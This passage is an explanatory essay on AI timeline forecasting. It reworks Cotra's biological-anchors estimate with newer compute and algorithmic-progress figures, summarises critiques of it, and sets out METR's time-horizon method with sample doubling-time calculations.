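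A short calculation shows how much this matters. In 2020 the largest training run used about 10²³ FLOP, so the 10³³ anchor was ten powers of ten away. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time needed is

t = 10 / log₁₀(g)

With g at 3.6, this is 18 years, which gives 2038. With g at 10.7, it is 9.7 years, or about 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model.

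Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 program had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score. Later work suggested that algorithms for language models, which had much more room for improvement, improved faster than those for image recognition. Even the unadjusted 16 months would have been too slow, and the same calculation would have given about 2035.

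Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time, though his main complaint was about Moore's law. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such trends instead of ranges. The ranges would still be wide today. The 95% interval that Ho and colleagues found for language models has algorithms improving by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, which gives a date of 2032 at the slowest rate and 2028 at the fastest.

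Alexander thinks events have supported Cotra's expectation of smooth, measurable progress, since developers reached today's abilities mostly by scaling up and refining the methods of 2020. The main exception came in 2024, when models began to use much more computing to reason before answering. Alexander also thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction when he argued that AI would come sooner than 2050, either because existing methods would produce results quickly or because researchers would find new ones. So far, the first reason looks correct.

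Transformative AI has not yet arrived, however, so Cotra's median cannot be checked against the actual date. Alexander calls it about twenty years too late by comparing it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. Growth of 10.7-fold a year will lead to transformative AI in 2030 only if 10³³ FLOP is about the right requirement. Events since 2020 have tested the growth rates much more than the anchors.

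### From brain size to task length

In 2022 several forecasts still agreed on roughly the middle of the century. The median forecast among users of the forecasting site Metaculus was 2052, and a survey of 352 AI researchers gave 2062 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Cotra moved her median to 2040 that year. By 2026, Alexander put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. His range is one writer's impression rather than a survey result, and it leaves out the sceptics whose dates would widen it most.

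Some forecasters still use the anchors, as Crox's recalculation shows. Alexander found that the choice among them matters little, because the largest and smallest roughly cancel out. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result.

Much of the discussion has moved to the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the time horizon. This measures ability, unlike Cotra's horizon, which was how long a system must wait to learn whether it has done well. By 2026 the time horizons of the best models had grown from seconds to many hours.

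The AI Futures team, another group of forecasters, guessed that AI would begin seriously speeding up its own development when it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. If the horizon is now H, the target is G and the horizon doubles every D months, the time left is

t = D · log₂(G / H)

Suppose the horizon is an 8-hour working day and the target is a 160-hour working month. Reaching the target takes 4.3 doublings, which is about 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 30 months if it doubles every seven.

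This calculation starts from what AI systems have done and needs no estimate of neurons or synapses, but someone still has to choose the target task length. Alexander notes that a few weeks on METR's scale may not mean a few weeks of ordinary work, since the tasks are only a sample of what people do in a job. If the real requirement is ten times as long, the forecast date is 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months at the faster rate.
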